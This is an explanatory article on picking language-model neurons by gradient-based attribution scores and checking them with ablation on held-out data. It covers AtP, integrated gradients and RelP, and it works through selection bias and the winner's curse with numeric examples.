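# Choosing neurons by attribution score and testing them on held-out data

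## What is being selected, and from what data

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts. In a large language model, a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it, the smallest parts that researchers usually examine are neurons. A common type of study looks for the few neurons, out of several hundred thousand, that drive one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or naming the capital of a state. Testing every neuron properly would take too much computation, so researchers score them all with a quicker method on a small sample of text and report the highest scorers. With so many uncertain scores, the highest tend to be overestimates. Some neurons make the list because of the particular sentences in the sample, and have much less effect, or none,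 on other sentences.

### Neurons and positions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information from one place in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each place on its own. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers from which the model computes its prediction after the last layer.

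The MLP multiplies its input by a weight matrix and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a long list of numbers called the hidden activations. A second matrix, the output projection (or "down projection"), turns that list back into one of the residual stream's length. A neuron is one entry in the hidden activations. In the notation of *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), the activations are a = act(xW₁) and the output is aW₂, so neuron j is aⱼ. Its contribution to the residual stream is aⱼ times row j of W₂ (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, *Weight Patching*, 2026). The row is fixed after training, so only the activation changes with the text. Many newer models use a gated MLP, where the activation is the product of two projections of the input, but a neuron is still one entry in the list.

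Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons took the MLP's output, after the projection, as their "neurons". Findings about these outputs do not carry over to the activations before the projection, or the reverse.

A model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each token it predicts the next one. A position is a token in a particular text where a researcher studies the model's prediction. In "The parents", the position of interest is "parents", because the model has to favour "are" over "is" as the next token.

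A neuron has an activation at every token of the text, so the researcher must also decide at which tokens to change it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotional expression, switches neurons off at the last token only, while *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* does so at every token but the first. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two tokens as two items, each with its own score. A claim that a neuron in layer 12 matters is therefore incomplete without the tokens at which the researcher changed it.

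### Measuring an effect

An effect is a change in a number called the metric. The metric is usually the difference between two logits. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". If the model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 12.0 (the logits here are invented), the gap is 3.0, which makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", since e³ is about 20. If switching off one neuron lowers "Mary" to 14.2 and raises "John" to 12.4, the gap falls to 1.8 and the odds to about six to one. The neuron's effect at this position is the change in the gap, −1.2.

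If both logits had fallen by 2, the gap would have stayed at 3.0 and the neuron would have had no measured effect. This is intended, because the gap is meant to exclude neurons that only promote names in general. But a third of the change in the example came from a rise in the "John" logit rather than a fall in the "Mary" logit, and the gap alone doesn't show this, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the separate logits. They also prefer the gap to a plain probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

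Switching a neuron off is one form of ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with another value and rerunning the model. The replacement may be zero, the neuron's average over a body of text, or its value on another input. Zero is the simplest choice, but the average is somewhat safer, because zero may not be a neutral value for a given neuron, and fixing the neuron at zero may put the rest of the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

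Patching is the more targeted method. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation in one run with its activation on another chosen input. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and stores the neuron's activation, then substitutes it while running the Colosseum prompt and measures how the gap between "Rome" and "Paris" changes. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so a neuron that deals only with those features has nearly the same activation in each, and patching it changes little. Patching therefore reveals neurons that respond to the difference between the two landmarks. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the other input would instead reveal neurons that handle the language.

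A neuron's measured effect also depends on the direction of the intervention. Suppose that the model answers "Rome" only if two neurons both carry the information about the Colosseum. Putting the Louvre value into either neuron during the Colosseum run breaks the answer, but putting the Colosseum value into just one of them during the Louvre run restores nothing. Each neuron looks essential in the first experiment and idle in the second, though both experiments are sound. An effect is therefore specific to a metric, a kind of intervention and a set of positions. If a study changes any of these between choosing its neurons and testing them, it tests a different effect from the one it used to choose them.

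### Why nobody ablates everything

Arora and colleagues mainly use Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. Each layer has an MLP with 14,336 neurons, so the model has 32 × 14,336 = 458,752 MLP neurons. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) does the same calculation for a model of this shape. Newer open models have similar or larger counts. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives 430,080 for Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and its figures imply about 1.3 million for Gemma 4 31B.

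Each ablation needs its own run of the model, so ablating Llama's 458,752 neurons on 50 positions takes nearly 23 million runs. Assuming a hundred runs a second, though hardware varies, that would take a little over two and a half days, which is slow but possible. Ablating each neuron separately at each of twenty tokens in the prompt would take 53 days, for one metric and one kind of ablation. Long texts need far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, an older DeepMind model. Researchers therefore use an attribution score, which takes much less compute and estimates, usually from gradients, how much the metric would change if they ablated or patched the neuron.

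There are far fewer positions than neurons. Arora and colleagues use 50 questions in their case study of state capitals. *A Implies B* (2024), which studies how models solve small logic problems, uses 60 samples per experiment by default. With 50 positions and 458,752 neurons, there are more than nine thousand candidate neurons for every position.

Some problems with choosing neurons by attribution score would remain even with much more compute. Ablating every neuron exactly at all 50 positions would remove the error in estimating each neuron's effect, but the researcher would still be picking the top neuron from nearly half a million averages, each taken over the same 50 positions.

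### From scores to a tested list

The whole task has five steps, and their order matters.

1. Score every neuron on a sample of positions where the behaviour occurs.
2. Rank the neurons by score.
3. Shortlist the top of the ranking. These neurons are the candidate set. Many researchers run real ablations at this stage and drop the neurons that turn out to do nothing.
4. Freeze the candidate set, so that no neuron can enter or leave it, along with the metric and the kind of ablation.
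5. Test the frozen set by real ablation or patching on positions that had no part in the earlier steps.

At the shortlisting stage, Kramár and colleagues recommend a step they call verification, which means going down the ranking and actually patching each of the top items. This catches neurons whose attribution score was a poor estimate of their effect. If the patching uses the same prompts as the scoring, it cannot catch neurons that have a real effect on those prompts but none elsewhere, so it does not replace the final test on held-out data.

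Lazaridis and colleagues follow all five steps in their search for neurons behind a fault that makes Gemma 4 models repeat themselves. They rank neurons by attribution, try out edits to the top ones, and freeze the edits they choose. They then run the edited models on new random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in text generation) and on six prompts they had not used for choosing. Four of the six are paraphrases of earlier prompts, so the test covers variations on earlier prompts better than new tasks.

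### Three claims that sound alike

A study may claim that a neuron mattered at one position in one sentence. If the researcher ablated the neuron there and the gap fell from 3.0 to 1.8, the claim is true, even if the neuron was the most extreme of half a million. The rerun measures the effect exactly, apart from rounding in the arithmetic, so the drop is not due to chance. But it doesn't show whether the neuron matters in any other sentence.

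Or the claim may be that the neuron matters on average for this behaviour. This claim covers a whole population of positions, nearly all of which the researcher has never examined. The neuron's true effect is its average measured effect over that population. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution in much this way, as the size of its average effect over a distribution of prompts. A neuron can matter at every position and still have a true effect of zero, for example, if it widens the gap by 1 in half of the sentences and narrows it by 1 in the other half.

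The strongest claim is that the neuron is among the most important ones for the behaviour. Whether this is true also depends on the true effects of all the other neurons. Testing a shortlist of 100 neurons on fresh positions doesn't measure the effect of a neuron that the scoring underrated and ranked 101st. A neuron can easily have a solid average effect without being one of the 100 most important.

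Unlike the claim about a single position, the claims about average effect and rank go beyond the data that the researcher examined, so both need evidence from other positions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between older work on large networks, which tried to answer "Why did my model make this particular decision?", and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model solves a general class of problems. In most papers that list neurons "for" a behaviour, the claim is meant to be general, so a reader should check whether the evidence is general too.

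Researchers have to name the population their claim covers, because this determines how far the claim goes beyond the data. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching supports no statement about behaviour outside the distribution of prompts used. Arora and colleagues study subject-verb agreement with sentences from four templates, one of which gives "The secretaries near the cars". New sentences from that template are a fair test of a claim about sentences of the same form, but no number of them is enough to test a claim about agreement in English.

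### The two sets of positions

The selection set contains the positions the researcher uses to score and rank the neurons. The held-out set contains positions the researcher did not use to choose the neurons or any setting of the analysis, such as the length of the shortlist. For subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues choose their neurons on 300 sentence pairs and evaluate them on 40 others.

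Selection bias, in the sense needed here, is error that arises because the same data serve both to choose the neurons and to measure them. (Epidemiologists mostly use the phrase for something else, a distortion in which people end up in a study.)

Suppose a football club looking for a penalty taker gives 200 teenagers ten kicks each, and all of them are equally good, scoring 70% of the time. Five or six can be expected to score all ten by luck. The club signs one of these players and records his scoring rate as 100%, but over the next season he scores 70%. The club counted his goals correctly but overestimated his ability because it used the same ten kicks to select him and to estimate his scoring rate. In a real trial the players would differ in ability, so a perfect score would be some evidence of talent, but the club would still need to see the player take more penalties to learn how good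 he is.

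## Scoring neurons and making a shortlist

Attribution scoring takes little compute because one calculation covers every neuron. Each score relies on the gradient, the rate at which the metric changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes all the gradients in a single backward pass. Kramár and colleagues count two ordinary runs and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many neurons the model has.

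### The first-order score

Suppose a neuron has activation a, and the gradient of the metric at that activation is g. If the metric kept changing at that rate, setting the activation to zero would change the metric by −a × g. The product a × g therefore estimates how much the neuron adds to the metric, and it is the usual score for zero ablation. In patching, the activation moves to a′, its value on the other prompt, so the estimated change is (a′ − a) × g. Mean ablation uses the same formula with the neuron's average activation in place of a′. If the researcher changes a neuron at several tokens, the estimated total change is the sum of the estimates for each token.

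Neel Nanda proposed the patching version, called attribution patching (AtP), in 2022. Papers differ on the score's sign. Kramár and colleagues use (a′ − a) × g, which estimates the change in the metric, while Arora and colleagues use (a − a′) × g, so a positive score means the neuron supports the behaviour.

The table shows one hypothetical neuron at three positions in a study of verb agreement. The metric is the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms.

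| Position | a | g | Score for zero ablation (a × g) | Real change from zero ablation | a′ | Estimated change from patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0.4 | −0.72 |
| Second | 1.5 | −0.40 | −0.60 | +0.55 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −1.00 | 1.0 | −0.02 |

At the first position, the neuron supports the right verb, and the score of 0.90 is close to the real loss of 0.85. At the second position, it works against the right verb, so ablation would widen the gap. The patching estimate there is zero because the neuron has the same activation on both prompts, so it must be responding to something the singular and plural sentences share.

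The score is badly wrong at the third position, where ablation lowers the gap by 1.00 and the estimate is 0.03. This would happen if the neuron's contribution to the gap followed tanh(a), which climbs steeply from zero and levels off just below 1. At an activation of 3 the curve is almost flat, so a small change in the activation barely changes the gap. Ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the whole contribution, but the score is small because it uses the slope at 3.

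### Repairs for the straight-line estimate

Integrated gradients accounts for curves by averaging the gradient at several points between the baseline (zero, or the activation on the other prompt) and the actual activation. The score is this average times the change in activation from the baseline. With ten equal steps from 0 to 3, the average slope of the tanh curve is 0.28 and the score is 0.85, much closer to 1.00. More steps would bring the score closer still.

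Integrated gradients is slow when applied to each neuron separately. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) did this for 256 neurons in a layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. It took about 73 seconds with four points per neuron, while actually patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. Integrated gradients saves time only when many neurons move along their paths together, and then each neuron's gradient also reflects the changes in the others. Arora and colleagues, who use ten backward passes, list several versions that differ in what moves, and point out that these may not keep the mathematical guarantees of the original.

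Relevance propagation needs only one backward pass. Arora and colleagues use a version called RelP, which computes gradients while holding three parts of the model constant at their values on this prompt: the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the curved factor in the MLP's activation function. In the tanh example, this means replacing the curve with a straight line from the origin to the neuron's current point. The line's slope is 0.33, so the score is 3 × 0.33, or 1.00, which is exactly right.

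The line is exact only for a baseline of zero. If the researcher patches the neuron from 3 to 1, the real change is −0.23. The line predicts −0.66 and the plain gradient predicts −0.02, so the line's error (0.43) is about twice the plain gradient's (0.21).

RelP also needs a correction for gated MLPs, where the activation is a product of two factors. If the factors are 2 and 3, the product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The "half rule" halves the gradient at each product. Without it, the score would double every time a path crossed a gated MLP.

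Kramár and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur even when no curve bends sharply. A neuron may act on the output both directly and through later layers. Suppose ablating it changes the gap by −1.00 directly and by +0.80 through a later layer, for a total of −0.20. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by a quarter, the two parts cancel and the neuron scores zero.

Their improved method, AtP*, was an early attempt to catch such neurons. For each layer, it sets the gradient through that layer to zero and recomputes the scores, which breaks up the cancellation. It then averages the absolute values of these scores. The method takes one extra backward pass per layer. AtP* also has a fix for flat regions in attention, but it applies to the inputs of attention heads and doesn't help with MLP neurons.

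### Combining the positions

A neuron has one score per position, so the researcher has to turn these scores into a single number before ranking neurons. The table below compares the neuron from the worked example with two other invented neurons. The last column shows the number of positions where the score's absolute value is above 0.3.

| Neuron | Scores at the three positions | Mean | Mean absolute value | Maximum | Positions above 0.3 |
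|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.90, −0.60, 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 2 |
| One large score | 1.20, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Steady | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 3 |

Each neuron ranks first under at least one rule. Approximation error also affects the ranking. The real contributions of the neuron in the worked example are 0.85, −0.55 and 1.00, which average 0.43. That would be the highest mean if the other two neurons' scores were exact, but one flat gradient lowers the neuron's mean score enough to rank it last.

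The plain mean comes closest to the true effect, which is also an average. It favours neurons that have an effect in the same direction in most sentences, though one very large score can also put a neuron at the top of the ranking. Arora and colleagues average signed scores in their agreement study.

The mean absolute value favours neurons with large effects in either direction, including those that help in some sentences and hurt in others. Kramár and colleagues use it for their estimates because positive and negative estimates could otherwise cancel, causing a neuron to be missed. But they define a neuron's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, so a neuron whose actual effects cancel can rank high on the estimate even though its contribution is zero. Taking absolute values also inflates scores that are mostly noise.

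Taking the maximum makes sense when the behaviour has rare triggers, such as one irregular noun, because the neuron that handles that noun would have a low average score over many sentences. However, a single spuriously high score is then enough to put a neuron on the shortlist.

Counting the positions where a neuron's score exceeds the cut-off favours neurons that contribute steadily, and ignores how far each score exceeds it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to ten million prompts in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. For each prompt, they keep the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They then look for groups of neurons that appear together more often than their separate frequencies would predict.

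Some neurons make the shortlist on almost any text. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 neurons that were among the top scorers on more than a fifth of all prompts. Arora and colleagues removed 12 by hand from their case studies because they appeared in every dataset. At least three neurons are on both lists (4786 in layer 2, 7012 in layer 5 and 4208 in layer 13), although the two teams used different scores and different versions of Llama. The score a × g tends to be high for such neurons because their activations are large on all kinds of input, while a patching score tends to be low because a′ is close to a.

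Whether to remove them depends on the claim. They may well be necessary for verb agreement, but they are not specific to it.

Another way to combine scores is to use labels. In a study of addition, Arora and colleagues look for neurons tied to a property of the answer, such as a last digit of 7. They rank each neuron by the probability that its score on a random problem with that property exceeds its score on a random problem without it. This favours specialised neurons over strong ones, so a neuron with a tiny effect can rank first if its score is reliably higher on problems with the property.

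### Cutting the ranking

The researcher must also choose whether to rank neurons by signed score or by absolute value. A signed ranking keeps only the neurons that support the behaviour. Ranking by absolute value also keeps those that suppress it, which can matter just as much for predicting what the model will do. When Arora and colleagues trace the neurons behind state capitals, they keep only positive scores above a cut-off, which excludes any neuron that suppresses the correct capital.

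The simplest shortlist is the top k neurons by score. This makes lists from different methods easy to compare, but it returns k neurons even if the behaviour depends on fewer, or on none. It also tends to favour neurons near the output. For sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", Arora and colleagues list the leading neurons in a circuit of 500 items, each a neuron at one token. The ten highest scores all belong to the last token before the verb, and seven of them are in the last three of the 32 layers. The neurons that register whether "secretaries" is plural are mostly in the middle layers, and the highest score at that word is 0.151, compared with 0.516 at the last token. A list of ten would therefore include neurons that act on the verb but none at the subject.

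A threshold lets the length of the list vary with the data. For the capitals task, Arora and colleagues kept each neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. This left 257 neurons for the question about the state containing Dallas. They then picked 23 by hand because those neurons' automatically written descriptions were particularly meaningful. This second selection on the same prompt favours neurons that are easy to describe.

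Shilov and colleagues take five neurons from each of 30 layers, or 150 per prompt, so a layer with low scores gets as many places as one with high scores. This quota keeps neurons from early and middle layers on the shortlist, but it leaves out at least five important neurons in a layer where ten matter. They also exclude the last two layers, where they found scores spread over more neurons. Six of the ten highest-scoring neurons in the secretaries example are in those two layers, so this method would miss them.

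### How well the scores predict real interventions

For single neurons on a given prompt, the plain first-order score is quite accurate. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B and compared the measured effects with the estimates. The sum of the absolute errors was 1.5% of the sum of the absolute effects for a task of working out which person a sentence refers to, 1.8% for completing facts and 1.4% for verb agreement. Patching one neuron out of 14,336 usually disturbs the rest of the model very little, and a straight line approximates small disturbances well. But these percentages are totals over a whole layer, and a single neuron on a flat part of its curve can still have a badly wrong score. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

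Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested gradient scores on latents instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a long list. Among single-latent ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which regresses the model's output on the latent's activation, predicted the direction correctly in only 17 to 35%.

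Guo and colleagues give the example prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on how activations vary with the output ranked one latent first, but ablating it barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, and the gradient came close to predicting both results. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates the difference. Sets of latents chosen by attribution had larger average ablation effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, which is stronger evidence. This supports using gradients to choose what to ablate, although latents are not neurons and predicting the sign of an effect correctly doesn't mean predicting its size.

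Shilov and colleagues used 852,263 prompts to compare eight scoring formulas on neurons. They searched for groups of neurons with each formula and counted the prompts that the resulting groups explained. A group explained a prompt if removing the group substantially changed the prediction, and if keeping it while ablating the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except the always-active ones, mostly preserved the prediction.

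| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next token's log probability | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's output row | 2.74% |
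| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Groups with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Choosing neurons by activation did slightly worse than shuffling the members of the best formula's groups. The gradient accounts for most of the improvement, and multiplying it by the activation adds a good deal more. The choice of metric matters less. These percentages measure the performance of the whole search, including the grouping step, so they do not show how accurate any one score is.

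Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to addition by another method. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on addition problems included 17 of the 28. The earlier work had also found 15 neurons relevant to questions about weekdays, and the top 40 for those questions included 14 of them. Forty neurons picked at random would include fewer than one from either set on average, so the agreement is strong, but a shortlist of 40 would have missed 11 of the addition neurons.

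Arora and colleagues test whole sets. They keep the top-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average values and measure how much of the gap between the verb forms remains. A score of 0 matches the result with all neurons ablated, and 1 matches the intact model. About a hundred neurons are enough to control verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 200 chosen by RelP score close to 1 on the held-out sentences. Integrated gradients needs more neurons for the same result. A good score for the set does not show that every neuron in it matters, since a set of 200 could include many that contribute little or nothing.

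RelP's advantage may be specific to small components. Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores whole attention heads and MLP blocks. RelP and a plain first-order score both averaged a distance of 0.08 from the intact model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. Two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16.

A newer alternative learns the scores by training. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) starts every component with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random list length, partly replaces the activations of components outside the list with those from another prompt, and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The method had the best score on the same benchmark, 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. On a measure that rewards small sets, it beat integrated gradients for some kinds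 of component and fell slightly behind for others. It took 5,000 training steps in the experiments that included neurons, so a gradient score still takes far less compute for a first shortlist.

### Measuring the leaders again

Verifying a short list by actually ablating or patching the top-ranked neurons takes little time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemma, estimating scores for a whole layer took about 0.3 seconds per prompt, and re-measuring the top neurons brought the total to between 1.3 and 2.6 seconds.

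Verification cannot find neurons that scored too low to be re-measured. Kramár and colleagues propose a check for these. After patching the top-scoring neurons, the researcher patches random subsets of the rest, many neurons at a time. If a neuron with a large effect had been missed, the subsets containing it would tend to change the metric more than the others. When many subsets produce only small changes, the researcher can put a statistical limit on how large a missed effect is likely to be. Effects within a subset can cancel, so the check cannot guarantee that no large effect was missed.

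Re-measuring neurons one at a time can also lead a researcher to discard neurons that matter. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in six layers that make Llama favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". They measured the effect of removing these neurons by KL divergence, which is zero when the model's predictions do not change. All the other MLP neurons in those layers were already ablated, except the always-active ones. Removing all six neurons gave a divergence of 4.56, but removing any single one left it between 0.06 and 0.07, about the same as with all six in place. The neurons can compensate for each other, so a researcher who ablated them singly might discard all six. But in a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. It is safer to ablate top-scoring neurons in groups as well as individually before discarding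 any.

Zhang and colleagues use measurements of some neurons to correct the scores of the rest. On a single prompt, many neurons' scores have errors of the same sign. The researchers use 64 of their 256 measurements per layer on neurons drawn evenly from eight bands of score size, take the median error, and add it to the score of every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 measurements go to the remaining neurons with the highest scores. On Gemma, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the highest-scoring neurons.

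The correction improves the estimated sizes more than the shortlist. It adds the same amount to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron, so their signed order stays the same. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects.

The correction had to be calculated from a representative sample, because the errors of top-scoring neurons were a poor guide to the errors of the others. When Zhang and colleagues calculated it from the top-scoring neurons instead, the average error went up in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks.

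Zhang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they corrected attention heads' average effects over many prompts. They learned each head's typical error from 50 prompts and applied the correction to 100 others. For completing facts, the error in the average effects fell by 75 to 79%. For working out which person a sentence refers to, the error rose by 52% in one of the two models. They consider the result consistent with selection bias. They had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were large, and a head's error on those prompts can differ from its error on a typical prompt.

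## Why the top-ranked neurons look stronger than they are

The measured effect of ablating a neuron is noisy because it depends on which examples are sampled. The language model itself is deterministic, so ablating the same neuron at the same position in the same example twice gives the same result.

The noise comes from measuring only a sample of positions, because a neuron's effect varies from one position to another. Suppose a neuron widens the gap between two logits by 0.5 in half of all sentences and narrows it by 0.5 in the other half, so its true average effect is zero. A sample of 50 sentences will seldom split evenly. About one sample in ten has at least 30 sentences where the neuron widens the gap, which gives an average effect of 0.10 or more even though every measurement is exact.

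The observed mean is x = μ + ε, where μ is the true effect and ε is the sampling error. If the researcher draws n positions independently, ε averages zero over repeated samples and has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the neuron's effect across positions. The standard error is the square root of this variance, σ/√n. In the example σ is 0.5, so the standard error with 50 positions is 0.07, and halving it would take 200 positions. Positions from the same text or template tend to be similar, so the true standard error is often larger than this formula gives.

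For a neuron picked in advance, the error is zero on average. For the neuron at the top of a ranking it is not, because a positive error makes a neuron more likely to come first. (In the examples below, a positive effect means that the neuron supports the behaviour.)

### The best of 100,000 neurons

Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and none has any true effect. If their errors are independent and normal with the same standard error, the highest observed mean will average about 4.4 standard errors above zero. A normal error exceeds 4.26 standard errors about once in 100,000 draws, so the largest of 100,000 errors is usually near that value, and occasional larger ones raise the average to 4.4.

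If σ is 1 and the researcher uses 50 positions, 4.4 standard errors is 0.62. An effect of that size would mean that ablating the neuron typically cuts the odds of the right answer over the wrong one almost in half, but this neuron's true effect is zero. The runners-up also have high scores, with the top 100 neurons averaging about 3.4 standard errors above zero.

This figure grows slowly with the number of neurons. It is 2.5 standard errors for the best of 100 neurons, 3.2 for the best of 1,000 and 4.7 for the best of the 458,752 in Llama 3.1 8B. Searching only one of Llama's layers, which has 14,336 neurons, would lower the figure to about 3.9. Using four times as many positions would help more, because it would halve the standard error.

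The errors in real neurons' scores are correlated, because the researcher scores all the neurons at the same positions and many respond to similar things. This usually lowers the expected maximum score, but not by much. If 100,000 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, the top score would still be about 3.9 standard errors above zero.

The highest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value, an effect called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions for offshore oil leases. Each company estimated how much oil a site held, and the company with the highest estimate tended to win the lease and pay too much.

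### How much of a high score is real

In a real model some neurons do matter, so part of a high observed mean is usually genuine. To work out how much, suppose that the neurons' true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that every neuron has the same standard error s. The observed means then have variance τ² + s². Among neurons with observed mean x, the average true effect is

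E[μ | x] = x × τ² / (τ² + s²).

This is the ordinary regression of true effects on observed means. A regression's slope is the covariance divided by the variance of the predictor. Here the covariance is τ², because the errors are unrelated to the true effects, and the predictor's variance is τ² + s². The slope is therefore τ² / (τ² + s²), the share of the variation in observed means that comes from real differences between neurons. Multiplying an estimate by this share pulls it toward the average, which is called shrinkage.

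In a set of 100,000 neurons with τ = 0.1 and σ = 1, true effects are typically around 0.1 in size, while each neuron's effect varies by about 1 from position to position. With 100 positions, s is 0.1 and the observed means have a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.01), or 0.141. The top neuron's observed mean is about 4.4 × 0.141 = 0.62. Half of the variance in observed means comes from real differences between neurons, so the top neuron's expected true effect is half its observed mean, or 0.31.

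| Positions | Standard error | Top neuron's observed mean | Its expected true effect | Observed ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 0.13 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.1 |

As the sample grows, the top-ranked neuron's observed mean falls and its expected true effect rises. A study with 10 positions would therefore report a higher observed mean than a study with 1,000, for a neuron that is probably much weaker. The strongest neuron in this model has a true effect of about 0.44. The neuron that ranks first with 10 positions has an expected true effect less than a third as large, and about an 8% chance of a negative true effect, meaning that on average it works against the behaviour.

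### When a few neurons do most of the work

The true effects of neurons may well be heavy-tailed, meaning that they include more extreme values than a normal distribution would. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons can nearly reproduce Llama's verb agreement, which suggests that a small minority of neurons have much larger effects than the rest.

As an extreme case, suppose that ten neurons have a true effect of 1 and the other 99,990 have none, with σ = 1 as before. With 100 positions, the highest observed mean among the neurons with no effect is about 0.44. The other ten have observed means close to 1, so they are almost certainly the top ten. The highest of their means averages about 1.15, only about 15% above the true effect.

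The normal shrinkage formula would badly underestimate the effects of the ten important neurons here. Nearly all the true effects are zero, so their variance is only 0.0001, and the formula would shrink an observed mean of 1.0 to 0.01, as if almost all of it were noise.

With 10 positions, however, the standard error rises to 0.32. About 78 idle neurons and about five of the ten real ones have observed means of at least 1.0, so a neuron with a mean that high has only a 6% chance of being real. A heavy tail makes the top of the ranking reliable only when the standard error is small compared with the large effects.

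### Neurons that fire rarely

So far the errors have followed a normal distribution, but this is often a poor assumption for a neuron that is active on only a few inputs. For example, a neuron with an effect of 1 at 2% of positions and 0 elsewhere has a true effect of 0.02. A second neuron with an effect of 0.08 at every position is four times as important on average.

A sample of ten positions has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, chance of including at least one where the rare neuron acts. When it does, the neuron's observed mean is at least 0.1, which puts it above the steady neuron. In the other 82% of samples, its observed mean is zero. The average over all samples is still 0.02, so the estimate is unbiased before selection. But the rare neuron ranks above the steady one only in samples where its observed mean is at least five times its true mean.

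If the model has 1,000 neurons like this, each with its own trigger, about 180 of them will outrank the steady neuron. With a different ten positions, the 180 would be mostly different neurons. With 100 positions, a rare neuron needs at least nine triggers in the sample to score above 0.08, which has about a one in 5,000 chance of happening.

The variation within the sample does not reliably show how large this error is. When the sample contains no triggers, the rare neuron scores zero at every position, so its estimated standard error is also zero. A researcher could then conclude that the neuron does nothing, based on an estimate that looks very precise.

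The rare neuron's true effect is 0.02 if the claim covers all positions, and 1 if the claim covers only positions with the neuron's trigger.

### Averages of absolute values

A large enough sample would correct all of these errors, but not the bias from averaging absolute values, which removes the minus signs before positive and negative effects can cancel.

A neuron whose effect varies normally across positions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, has a mean absolute effect of √(2/π), or about 0.798. Measuring more positions brings the observed figure closer to this value, even though the true mean effect is zero. A neuron with a true mean effect of 0.1 and the same spread has almost the same mean absolute effect, 0.802. A neuron with a steady effect of 0.5 ranks below both. When effects vary this much, ranking by mean absolute effect mostly reflects how variable the neurons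 are.

A researcher who wants to include both supporting and suppressing neurons can average the signed effects first and then take the absolute value. The result is also biased upward, but the bias shrinks with the standard error. For the first neuron, the bias is about 0.08 with 100 positions and 0.025 with 1,000. The mean absolute effect is still a sensible measure of how much a neuron matters at individual positions, whatever the direction.

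Approximation errors in the attribution score can persist in the same way, because a neuron that usually operates on a flat part of its curve will score too low on almost any sample.

### The wrong size and the wrong list

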